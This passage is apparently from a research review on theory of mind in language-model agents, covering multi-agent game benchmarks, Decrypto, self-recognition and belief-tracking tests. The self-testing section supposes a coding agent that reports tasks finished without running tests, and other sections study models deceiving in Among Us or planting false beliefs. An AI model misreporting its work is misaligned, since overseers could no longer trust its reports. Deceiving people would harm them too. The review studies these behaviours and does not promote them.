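Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. Nine used the two-player version of Running With Scissors, and eight used an eight-player version, in which the agent kept separate hypotheses about each opponent. Ten used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any one encounter by defecting but both do better over time by cooperating. In the other three, the agent cooked soup with a partner on the far side of a divided kitchen.

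They compared it with three other agents that used the same language model. ReAct reasons in writing before it acts, Reflexion also reviews how each plan turned out, and PlanReAct makes a high-level plan first. The remaining two comparisons, PPO and OPRE, were reinforcement learning systems that had trained on the games for a very large number of steps. These are average rewards over five episodes in some of the scenarios:

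| Opponent or partner | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | PlanReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 0.2 |
| Plays what beats the agent's last move | 23.2 | −3.5 | 21.1 | −0.1 |
| Skilled cook | 628.3 | 292.6 | 402.9 | 21.5 |
| Cook who never moves | 426.8 | 398.1 | 292.6 | 62.0 |
| Usually cooperates (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 78.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 102.5 |
| Tit-for-tat (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 52.5 | 33.9 | 42.2 | 37.4 |

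The agent had the highest average score in all nine two-player scenarios of Running With Scissors, in six of the eight with more players, and in all three kitchens. Some of the differences are too small to be meaningful. For example, given how much the episodes varied, PlanReAct did about as well against the opponent that plays whatever would have beaten the other player's last move. In the kitchens, modelling the partner helped most when the partner was skilled, and helped little when the partner never moved and the agent had to do everything itself.

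OPRE did best in eight of the ten Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, but this may have little to do with understanding partners. Cross and colleagues think it collected boxes more efficiently than their own agent, which often crossed the map for boxes it could have found nearby. They also point out that an agent can score well in this game by following a fixed rule, such as always defecting, without tracking what its partner does. Their agent did best against plain tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, because it cooperated steadily and sometimes forgave a defection. It also defected against certain partners until they switched to tit-for-tat, and then it began to cooperate.

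To find out which parts of the design mattered, Cross and colleagues removed some of them and replayed the two-player scissors game. The model played better when it inferred the opponent's strategy and planned a reply in separate calls than when it did everything in one. Scoring the hypotheses improved play further, and letting the model refine old hypotheses helped most against the opponent that responds to the agent's last move. GPT-4 found the right strategy by reasoning alone only some of the time. Keeping even a few earlier hypotheses provided much of the benefit. Keeping more than three made little further difference, and keeping more than five may have made play worse.

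The agent's rewards also rose sharply around the time it validated a hypothesis, after being close to zero or negative while it gathered information. This is good evidence that the loop works as intended, but weaker evidence that a language model would test its guesses unprompted. Cross and colleagues had designed the steps, explained the rules in the prompt, and told the model that an opponent might always play the same way or might be trying to counter it.

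### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that language models often fail at the last of the agent's five steps, choosing a reply to the predicted move. That step may therefore need its own instruction, even though it may look simple. *Position* also introduced the distinction between literal theory of mind, which in a game means predicting a partner, and functional theory of mind, which means adapting to that partner. Van Duijn and colleagues call the difference between the two the "Knowing-Doing Gap".

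Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by the distance between the partner's actions and the predicted ones. In their experiments this is just the percentage of moves that the model predicts correctly. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not playing as well as possible against this particular partner. If r*ₜ is what the best possible player would earn in round t and rₜ is what the model earns, the regret over T rounds is

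Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ), for t = 1 to T.

The simplest test was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, a player that always chooses paper has no regret, and one that chooses at random has a regret of about 1 point per round. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had made the best reply to its own predictions:

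| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round with the best reply to its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 predicted almost every move but played hardly better than chance. The simple learning program just keeps a table of which actions have worked well, without using a language model.

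Caution is an unlikely explanation for playing the three moves equally often. That strategy is the game's Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, so a cautious player might stick to it in case the partner changes. But in another experiment, Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B what its partner was about to do, and it still had a regret of 0.238 per round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising its reward. The model did worse than the simple learning program even though it had nothing left to predict.

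The high prediction scores also don't show that the agent understands its partner well. After twenty rounds of "rock", a system that continues text will tend to produce "rock" again. Mixtral predicted best, with 96.7 per cent accuracy, when Riemer and colleagues had it continue the record of the game. Its accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent when they posed the same task as a question, and to 33.5 per cent, about the same as guessing, when they asked it to reason first.

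DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, which had learned from a model trained to reason at length, showed the reverse pattern. It played slightly better than the simple learning program but predicted fewer than two-thirds of the moves. It lost this advantage against partners that used a tit-for-tat style of play. Its regret against them rose to 0.906 in rock, paper, scissors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicted 88.9 per cent of their moves but had a regret of 4.8 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the learning program. So correctly stating a partner's next move is neither sufficient nor necessary for adapting well to that partner.

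All of these are open models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may have narrowed the gap. But the results help explain why Hypothetical Minds asks its model for a prediction and a reply to it before every duel. Adding this step may not have been enough with a weaker model. When Riemer and colleagues had Mixtral predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it usually did better than when they asked for a move directly, but a large gap remained.

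### How many levels to reason

A player that acts on its predictions can still go wrong if it misjudges how deeply its partner is reasoning about it. For example, two delivery robots might meet at a doorway wide enough for only one. An order-0 robot doesn't model the other, so it drives on. An order-1 robot expects the other to drive on, so it waits. An order-2 robot expects the other to wait, so it drives on.

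Each robot assumes its partner reasons exactly one level less than it does, and coordination fails when this assumption leads it to expect the wrong move. A robot of order 1 waits, so it gets through smoothly with a partner of order 0 or 2, which goes. Two robots of order 1 both wait. A robot of order 2 collides with one of order 0 because both go, even though it reasons further than a robot of order 1, which would have waited. These orders are one lower than the levels of belief defined earlier, so a robot of order 1 holds a second-order belief about what its partner intends.

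*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports the same problem in teams of language model agents. Giving agents theory of mind improved their coordination only when their orders of reasoning were aligned. The paper proposes an agent that infers its partner's order during play and adjusts its own behaviour to match. It treats this inference as learning from expert advice, in which a learner with several advisers works out from experience which to follow. The approach is much like that of Hypothetical Minds, except that the competing hypotheses are about how deeply the partner reasons instead of which strategy it has.

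Partners can also reason equally deeply and still fail to coordinate because they have learned different conventions. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) studied this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with reinforcement learning agents trained on recorded games. The agents scored well with copies of themselves but much worse with partners trained on other data. Estimating how deeply the partner reasons would not fix this, because the agent doesn't know what a particular hint means to its partner.

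### Whether stated beliefs guide action

Cross and colleagues' loop relies on the model to turn a hypothesis about someone's mind into a prediction of what that person will do. If the model does this inconsistently, the hypothesis's score will partly reflect that inconsistency, and a true hypothesis can lose points.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested the link directly. In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in each container and likes at least one of the fruits. They gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and asked which container Jason would open. Its answers best matched a rule-based model of human reasoning that accounts for beliefs, desires and the effort of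 walking.

They then translated every case into a second setting with the same logic. In this one, Jason is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and he has beliefs about their genres. A single theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action should give matching answers in both settings. GPT-4o's predictions of what the character would do had a correlation of only 0.48 between the two settings. When they gave it the character's action and asked what he believed, the correlation was 0.78, but when they asked what he wanted, it was 0.18.

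Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, because waiting 85 minutes longer for a film is not obviously the same sacrifice as crossing a room for an orange. Muchovej and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o agreed less with the rule-based model in the second setting because the sacrifice changed from effort to time.

This explanation doesn't cover their last test, which stayed within one setting. If GPT-4o sees Jason walk past the box to the basket and infers that he likes oranges and thinks the box has only apples, then it should also predict that someone with those beliefs and desires will go to the basket. The inference doesn't have to be correct, only consistent with the model's own predictions, but GPT-4o often failed this test. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences, which is too strong, because the two can be related without agreeing perfectly.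 They also tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

Newer models have done better at using an understanding of beliefs to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task, which asks where Sally will look for an object. They put the model in charge of the scene and gave it a goal, such as making Sally believe that an object is in one room when it is in another. The model could send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, but couldn't tell the characters anything. To create a false belief, it might show Sally the object, send her away, and then move it.

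Six models attempted 600 of these tasks. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent and was the only one to do better than the human participants, although people's results varied less between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Both models and people did worse at creating false beliefs than true ones.

For every task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the same goal had come about and asked the model questions about what each character believed. They could therefore check whether a model that answered correctly also acted correctly. In the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the results for the four stronger models were:

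| Model | Answered the questions correctly | Completed the task by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models show the gap that Riemer and colleagues described, but GPT-5 does not. GPT-5's answers about a character's beliefs also gave little indication of how it would act. It completed 82 per cent of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and 73 per cent of those whose questions it had got wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at problems they solve by acting. Another possibility is that a model that acts can choose the simplest way to create a belief, whereas a model answering questions has to follow the story it is given.

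In his thesis, Mirakhor also questions what winning a game shows. In his version of Among Us, crewmates try to identify a hidden impostor, who tries to avoid suspicion. Language models played more than 8,700 games, and Mirakhor asked them for their beliefs at fixed points in each discussion. He compared the models' ratings, which he calculated from wins, with separate measures of their skills. Crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with how well they detected impostors (0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with how well they deceived others (0.22) and more with whether they survived (0.47), so an impostor can apparently win without being very good at deception.

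By contrast, the beliefs themselves were well calibrated. Beliefs are well calibrated when, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims given a 70 per cent chance turn out to be true. Mirakhor checked this on crewmates' pooled beliefs, so individual models could still have been too confident or too cautious. Good calibration also does not show that players voted according to their beliefs. The strong link between detection and winning suggests that crewmates used their beliefs, but some other ability could have improved both.

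### Running the loop on oneself

An agent could use Cross and colleagues' loop to test hypotheses about itself. A programming agent might write down "I report tasks as finished without running the tests" and "I skip the tests only when the change is small". Before each new task, it would use each hypothesis to predict whether it would run the tests, and afterwards it would update the hypotheses' scores by the same rule. A log records exactly what the agent did, so the evidence would be better than in Running With Scissors, where the agent has to estimate what its opponent played.

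The result would be self-knowledge of the kind the inferential account describes, a more elaborate way of predicting from one's own measured history. The agent would have no privileged access, because a second model with the same log and hypotheses could calculate the same scores.

When the same model both predicts and acts, it might ignore the hypothesis, silently work out what it would do, and predict that instead. A false hypothesis would then get points for predictions that weren't based on it. Having a second model predict from the same hypotheses would help detect this, because a hypothesis that accurately describes the agent should work for both models. The agent would also have to avoid reading its predictions before it acted, since it might follow them or deliberately do the opposite. Cross and colleagues didn't face this second problem because the opponents never saw the agent's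 predictions.

An agent that predicted its own behaviour accurately could still be wrong about its reasons. "I skip the tests because I am confident" and "I skip the tests because the prompt is long" score the same until the agent gets a long prompt for a task it is unsure about. People in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments could presumably have predicted many of their own choices while being wrong about the causes. The loop would also reveal little about rare behaviour, since a hypothesis about what the agent does in an emergency is tested only in emergencies.

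A validated hypothesis might not change what the agent does, either. Riemer and colleagues' models made correct predictions about a partner but failed to use them, and a model could likewise predict that it will skip the tests and then skip them. A developer could address this outside the model, for example with code that runs the tests automatically whenever the relevant score passes 0.7.

Neither Cross and colleagues nor the other researchers discussed here built such a self-testing agent, but two parts of Cross and colleagues' work come fairly close. In the kitchen, their agent checked whether its last plan had changed anything, so that it would not keep trying to pick up a tomato while holding a dish. They also tested a version of the scissors agent that wrote candidate strategies instead of hypotheses about its opponent. It scored each strategy by the reward that strategy earned, or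 by the model's estimate of what it would have earned. This version did well against opponents that adapted but struggled against those that always made the same move. Its strategies were about what the agent should do, though, and a strategy can score well without describing how the agent tends to behave.

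## A code game that compares one's own past belief with another's

An agent can check guesses about its behaviour against a log of what it did, but the log may not record what it believed at the time. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) used Decrypto, a board game about sending secret messages, to ask language models what they had believed before they learned the truth and what another player would have believed in their place.

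### The game

Alice and Bob form a team, and Eve tries to intercept their messages. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same throughout the game. Each turn has four steps:

1. Alice draws a secret code of three different digits, such as 4-1-3. There are 24 possible codes, and none comes up twice in a game.
2. She publicly gives three hints, one for the keyword behind each digit, in the order of the code. A hint must refer to the keyword's meaning, not to its spelling or sound.
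3. Bob, who knows the keywords, and Eve, who doesn't, each guess the code.
4. Everyone learns the code and both guesses, so Eve can see which digit each hint referred to.

Eve wins if she guesses two codes or if Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if they get through eight turns.

In Lupu and colleagues' example, the keywords are *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*, and the code is 4-1-3. Alice's hints are "two" for *plane*, "clone" for *star* and "AC/DC" for *thunder*. A geometric plane has two dimensions. Programmers can "clone" or "star" a project on GitHub, and if Bob doesn't know this, he might still think of the clone troopers in *Star Wars*. AC/DC is the band that recorded "Thunderstruck".

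Eve can only compare these hints with earlier ones. If the hints for digit 3 have been "lightning" and "Zeus", she may suspect that the third keyword relates to storms or electricity. "AC/DC" could then give the digit away, since the letters also stand for two kinds of electric current. So Alice has to consider what Eve has worked out so far, as well as what Bob knows about software and rock music.

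Bob can do better still if he takes into account what Alice expects of Eve. Lupu and colleagues derive the probability he should give to a code m after hearing the hints u:

P_Bob(m | u) ∝ P_Lit(m | u)^(λβ) × (1 − P_Eve(m | u))^(λε)

P_Lit is the probability of the code if Bob interprets the hints literally, and P_Eve is the probability that Eve guesses that code. λ measures how close Alice comes to choosing the best possible hints, while β and ε measure how much a miscommunication and an interception, respectively, would matter on this turn.

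Suppose the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Fusion" could refer to *star* (nuclear fusion) or *jazz* (the musical style), so the code could be 1-3-4 or 2-3-4. Suppose both fit equally well, no other code fits, and Eve would guess 1-3-4 with probability 0.6 and 2-3-4 with probability 0.1. If λ, β and ε are all 1, the two codes get weights of 0.4 and 0.9, so Bob should give 2-3-4 a probability of about 69 per cent. If the code had been 1-3-4, Alice would probably have avoided hints that made it so easy for Eve to guess. Lupu and colleagues call this second-order theory of mind, but Bob's belief about what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs is a third-order belief as defined earlier.

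Language models played the game poorly. When they played each other, Eve won most games because Alice's hints were generally too obvious. In one game, Llama 3.1-8B hinted at *house* with "dwelling", "abode", "mansion" and "residence", then with "shelter". Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which people played Alice and Bob, then replayed them with language models as Bob. The human pairs had won 40 per cent of their games, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 17 per cent.

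### What Eve thought before she saw the keywords

Lupu and colleagues adapted the Smarties task from a 1988 study by Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington, who also asked children what another child would think was in the tube. In Decrypto, the history of hints and codes takes the place of the closed tube, and the keywords take the place of the pencils. On every turn after the first, Eve received three separate prompts:

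- **Prompt A** asked her what the four keywords were.
- **Prompt B** told her the keywords and asked what she had thought they were beforehand.
- **Prompt C** told her the keywords and asked what a second interceptor would have thought they were beforehand.

Lupu and colleagues counted only the turns on which Eve answered prompt A incorrectly. Each of her answers to B and C met the weak criterion if it differed from the real keywords, and the strong criterion if it matched her answer to A.

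Suppose the keywords are *honey*, *population*, *equipment* and *loss*, and Eve answers prompt A with "sugar, city, tools, defeat". If she answers prompt B with the real keywords, she fails by both criteria, making the same mistake as a three-year-old who claims to have expected pencils. If she answers "bee, nation, machine, grief", she meets only the weak criterion. She meets the strong one only if she repeats "sugar, city, tools, defeat".

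Most models did well by the weak criterion, whether the question was about themselves or the second interceptor. Llama 3.1-70B did slightly better than newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and OpenAI's o1, which both reason at length before answering. No model scored above 10 per cent on either question by the strong criterion.

Neither criterion is a very good measure of what a model knows about its own beliefs. Almost any wrong answer meets the weak criterion, so a model only has to realise that it couldn't have known the keywords. The strong criterion requires four open-ended answers to all match the model's earlier guesses. If each word matched 56 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would match only about 10 per cent of the time, so a model could score very low while recovering more than half of its earlier guesses.

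### Memory, introspection or simulation

Eve can't pass the strong test by remembering her answer to prompt A, because the prompts are independent and Lupu and colleagues also removed the answers from the context for later turns. Her written reasoning from earlier turns remains and may contain clues such as "keyword 2 is associated with money", but anyone with the transcript could use these too. She may not even have settled on four words before she was given prompt A. In that case she has no past belief to recall, and has to answer prompt B by working out what she would have said.

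Introspection could still help in principle. In models of this kind, the activations for a piece of text don't change when more text follows. So if the model guessed a keyword while processing the history, and the prompt reveals the keywords only afterward, some trace of the guess may remain for it to use. But the models generally reason in writing before they answer. Much of the answer to prompt A probably came from that reasoning, which is no longer available when the model answers prompt B.

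Simulation seems a more likely way to pass. Eve would have to ignore the keywords and reconstruct what she would have guessed from the history. Lupu and colleagues think success probably requires either a consistent internal representation of the keywords or strong counterfactual reasoning of this kind.

Comparing prompts B and C could help distinguish simulation from introspection. The second interceptor has the same evidence as Eve, so a model that only simulates should match its answer to A about as often under either prompt. A model with access to its own earlier state should match more often under B. But the scores are 10 per cent or less, so any difference between them must be small. The strong criterion is also questionable for prompt C, because a second interceptor need not make the same guesses as the first. A model that predicts different guesses for her will fail, even if it accounts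 for the possibility that her beliefs are false.

The experiment lacks two useful comparisons. If Lupu and colleagues had asked prompt A again in different words, they would know how stable the guesses were. If a model's guesses change with the wording, it will have trouble predicting them, however well it knows itself. The researchers could also have asked a second model to predict Eve's answer from the same history, to see whether Eve had any advantage over an outside observer.

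### Predicting Eve's guess

The clearest failures were in perspective taking. Lupu and colleagues based their test of it on Jean Piaget's three mountains task, in which a child has to work out how a model landscape looks from someone else's position. After Alice had given her hints, they asked her to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code on about 52 per cent of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that she would guess it on nearly every turn. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of being right.

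In one game, the keywords were *hill*, *library*, *material* and *marriage*, and the first code was 1-4-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing Alice, gave the hints "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric". When asked to predict Eve's guess, it listed the four keywords among the things Eve knew and predicted 1-4-3. o1 reasoned similarly, and still predicted 1-4-3 when the prompt stated that Eve did not know the keywords. Llama 3.1-70B correctly observed that Eve could only guess at random, and predicted 2-3-4.

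The percentage of correct predictions doesn't reveal this mistake. A model that always predicts an interception will be right about 52 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1-70B, which didn't do this, was less accurate than the others. The mistake also shows that the models did not connect their predictions with their play. If Alice expected Eve to guess the code, she should have chosen different hints.

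Lupu and colleagues suspect that the newer models do worse because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers taught them to always give a definite answer. They did not test this explanation, and their evidence for a decline comes mainly from comparing newer models with Llama 3.1-70B. In 2026, Van Duijn and colleagues still cited Decrypto as a task on which reasoning models do worse than older ones.

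The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats the claim about state-of-the-art reasoning models without naming any. The newest model named in the 2025 version is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the finding may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. A summary for general readers published with the 2026 version compares the models' difficulties to those of children under five. This comparison fits the perspective-taking results better than the Smarties results, since most models avoided the young children's mistake of saying "pencils".

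### Playing with a copy

Lupu and colleagues found that language models coordinated about as well with a different model as with a copy of themselves, and that the number of miscommunications depended mainly on which model played Bob. If we understand others by using our own mind as a model, as the simulation account holds, a copy should have been the easiest partner to understand.

In one game, Llama 3.1-8B played all three roles. The keywords were *mother*, *cell*, *fort* and *device*. Playing Alice, the model gave the hint "biology" for *cell*, but when it played Bob, it took the same hint to mean *mother* and guessed the wrong code.

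Some much simpler programs did benefit from playing with a copy. They chose and interpreted hints using a published table of how similar words are to each other. When Alice and Bob had the same table, Bob never misread a hint, because Alice used only words that were closer to the intended keyword than to any other. When they had different tables and Alice chose from a wide range of hints, most games ended in miscommunication. For example, "oil" was the 50th closest word to "fire" in one table but wasn't in the top thousand in the other.

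The programs succeed because Alice checks every hint against the same table that Bob will use. A language model could do something similar by working out how it would interpret the hint if it were Bob, which might have revealed that "biology" was ambiguous. However, the published prompts don't mention that the partner is a copy, so the model had no particular reason to expect Bob to share its associations. Training may not easily solve the problem either, since researchers found that training models to predict their own behaviour did not help the models coordinate with copies of themselves.

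### Recognising a copy

A model that isn't told who its partner is could try to recognise a copy of itself from its writing. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 single responses to tasks, such as a solution to a maths problem or a summary of a news article. The models had to say whether each response came from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama or Mistral family, or answer that they couldn't tell. The study found that models were generally best at identifying their own family.

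This result is weaker than it sounds. Choi and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of a family's texts the model finds with how often it is right when it names that family. On the maths problems, the GPT models scored 0.37 for their own family. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so if all nine supplied equal numbers of texts, a model that always answered "GPT" would be right 2/9 of the time and find every GPT text. Its F1 score would be

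2 × (2/9 × 1) / (2/9 + 1) ≈ 0.36.

In another set of results, the GPT models scored 0.34 for their own family and no more than 0.02 for any other. They may simply have had a strong tendency to answer "GPT". Choi and colleagues got similar scores after shuffling the options, which rules out a preference for a particular letter but not for a particular name. The Claude models seemed to tell some families apart, but their score for GPT (0.41) was almost as high as for Claude (0.42).

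To recognise a copy of itself, a model has to identify the exact model and not just its family. When Choi and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the exact name of the model that it was talking to, its accuracy ranged from 0 to 26 per cent, depending on the other model, and it never identified its smaller relative Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models identified others with 33.8 per cent accuracy if those had been released before their own training data ended, compared with 14.9 per cent for later ones, probably because they had read text by the older models during training. A model is unlikely to have learned its own style this way, because its training data ends before its release.

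### Being told who the partner is

In one experiment, Choi and colleagues had a sender explain maths problems to a solver, and told the sender either the solver's name or only that it was "another agent". Giving the sender the name improved the solver's accuracy by up to 10 per cent, mostly when the solver was weak. The improvement was also more noticeable when senders wrote for themselves or a closely related model, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote for itself.

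Choi and colleagues offer two possible reasons, that senders draw on knowledge of themselves and that models better understand explanations from their own family. The second doesn't account for why revealing the solver's name helps, since the sender and solver are just as closely related when the sender doesn't know the name. The self-knowledge in the first may be only public information that a small model needs clear, structured explanations.

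In another experiment, each model answered questions twice, once knowing which model would judge its answer and once not, and the judge chose the answer it preferred. Most models did better when they knew the judge. But when DeepSeek knew that it would be judging itself, its answers won only 0.63 times as often as those it wrote without knowing the judge, even though it should have been the easiest judge for itself to simulate.

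Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, studied how models treat supposed copies in a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. If a player contributes C points and the total contribution is T, the player gets

(10 − C) + 1.6T/2.

Each point a player contributes therefore returns only 0.8 points to that player, so in a single round a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the other does. But if a player is sure that its partner, being a copy, will make the same choice, then T = 2C and the payoff is 10 + 0.6C, so even a selfish player should contribute all 10 points. Some decision theorists would reject this argument, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

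Long and Teplica told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing a model with their own name. In the first two experiments, the second statement was false. GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompts also told some models to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own points. The table gives the average change in contributions per round when a model read its own name:

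| Model | First experiment, both players collective | First experiment, both players selfish | Second experiment, both players collective | Second experiment, both players selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, selfish players contributed more when they thought they were playing themselves, as the argument about copies predicts. But players with collective instructions contributed less, which that argument doesn't predict. In the second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning, and no longer repeated the opponent's name every round. The effects became much smaller, and some reversed. A general understanding of what it means to play a copy should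 not depend so heavily on the wording.

In the third experiment, four real copies of the same model played together. Under collective instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when it knew the others' name, the opposite of its behaviour in the first two experiments. Under selfish instructions, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 Maverick stopped cooperating earlier. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any instructions.

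Long and Teplica don't know why the name makes a difference. They suspect that the models draw on knowledge of their own capabilities, since in some reasoning traces the models note that both players reason similarly well. But some models may not have recognised that their opponent was meant to be a copy, because the prompts gave only a name. In one trace from the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 took the name "Claude Sonnet 4" as a sign that it was playing "another AI". Long and Teplica also never gave a model the name of a different opponent. If GPT-4o changed its contributions just as much when told it was playing Claude, self-recognition would not explain the effect.

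## A game in which agents must notice what they do not know

Someone who has been out of the room may have outdated information. To notice this about itself, an agent only has to realise that things could have changed while it wasn't looking. It doesn't have to recover an old belief, as Eve did in Decrypto, or recognise a copy. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) examines whether language models notice that their own information may be outdated as readily as they notice that a teammate's may be.

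He judged the models by their moves in a text game rather than by what they said about anyone's mind. He took the same approach earlier in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), where models could answer a question themselves or hand it to a teammate.

### The rules

There are four players. A and B are the Blue team, C and D are the Red team, and the model always plays A. The prompt explains the rules and then describes a scene in a room with containers such as a bag, a box and a basket, each of which can hold one object. Players put objects into containers, move them, leave the room and come back. A player in the room knows everything that happens there. A player outside learns only who enters or leaves, and the rules state that the description will leave out anything that happens to the objects in the meantime.

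The scene ends with an announcement that one player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before the answer, A takes one action:

- **Ask** a player what a container holds, which costs half a point.
- **Tell** a player what a container holds, truthfully or not, which also costs half a point.
- **Pass**, which costs nothing.

The right action depends on who has to answer and what that player knows. Ackerman divided the scenarios into four tasks:

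| Task | Who answers | When A should ask or tell | When A should pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | A | A has left and others are still in the room (ask B) | A has watched the container throughout |
| Teammate Knowledge | B | B left and the contents changed (tell B) | B was in the room and saw the final contents |
| True vs False Belief | B | B left and the contents changed (tell B) | B left, but what B last saw there is still right |
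| Teammate vs Opponent | Any of them | A needs something B knows, or B needs something A knows | Only an opponent could supply or use the information |

When an opponent has to answer, Ackerman also accepts a lie.

In one Self Knowledge scenario, all four players start in the room. C puts an apple in the box, some time passes, and A leaves. The prompt announces that A will have to say what is in the box. The intended reasoning goes like this:

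1. A saw the apple go into the box but has since left, so A knows only what was there at that moment.
2. B, C and D are still inside, because A would have heard if anyone had left.
3. Any of them could have moved the apple, and the description would not mention it.
4. B is on A's team, can see what happens in the room, and has every reason to tell the truth.
5. A should therefore ask B, spending half a point to secure a full one.

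OpenAI's GPT-5 passed when it had to reply with only an action. When it could reason in writing first, it went through most of these steps and asked B.

### Results without a reasoning trace

Ackerman tested 28 models from seven providers, all released since May 2024. Each model saw 26 scenarios ten times, with different objects and containers. He also recruited ten people through Slack channels about AI alignment, and they played each scenario once. He weighted the tasks so that a player who always chose the same plausible action would score 50 per cent.

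The most revealing results come from models that could not write anything before acting. The first token of the reply settles whether the action is Ask, Tell or Pass, so these models had to choose in a single forward pass. People did well on all four tasks. The best recent models matched them on tasks about other players, but no model scored notably above chance on Self Knowledge. Five of the stronger models scored exactly 50 per cent:

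| Model | Self Knowledge | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 98.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 91.7% | 56.7% |

A score of exactly 50 per cent is what a model would get if it passed every time and never asked B for help.

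Judging by the last column, the models seem to understand others less well than Ackerman's summary suggests. A player who told B the answer whenever B was outside the room, and passed otherwise, would score 100 per cent on Teammate Knowledge and 50 per cent on True vs False Belief. Claude Opus 4.6 scores close to this, so it seems to notice that B is absent without checking whether B's information is still correct. But a player who asked whenever it was outside the room itself would get a perfect score on Self Knowledge. So most of these models apparently follow a crude rule about absence when the absent player is B but not when it is A.

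Ackerman writes that models older than GPT-5 fail at all of the tasks in this condition, but his results for individual models are less clear-cut. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 90 per cent on Teammate Knowledge.

He also found that Self Knowledge scores did not correlate with scores on any other task, or with a model's general ability or release date. This result is less informative than it might seem, because most of the stronger models have the same score, which leaves little variation among them to explain.

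To test whether the models were tracking beliefs at all, Ackerman made the scenarios harder in two ways. Adding irrelevant events had small, inconsistent effects. Adding changes in what someone knew or believed lowered the scores of models that had done well on the tasks about B. For example, an object might move away and back while B was outside, making B's belief false and then true again. Ackerman takes this drop to suggest that the models hold other players' beliefs in something like a limited working memory. But the models could instead have been using a shortcut, because a model that checked only whether anything had moved while B was outside would also get this example wrong.

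The game probably did not appear in the models' training data. Ackerman searched four open collections of training text, totaling about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from the prompt and found few or no matches for most of them. He could not search the private data that companies use.

### What a reasoning trace adds

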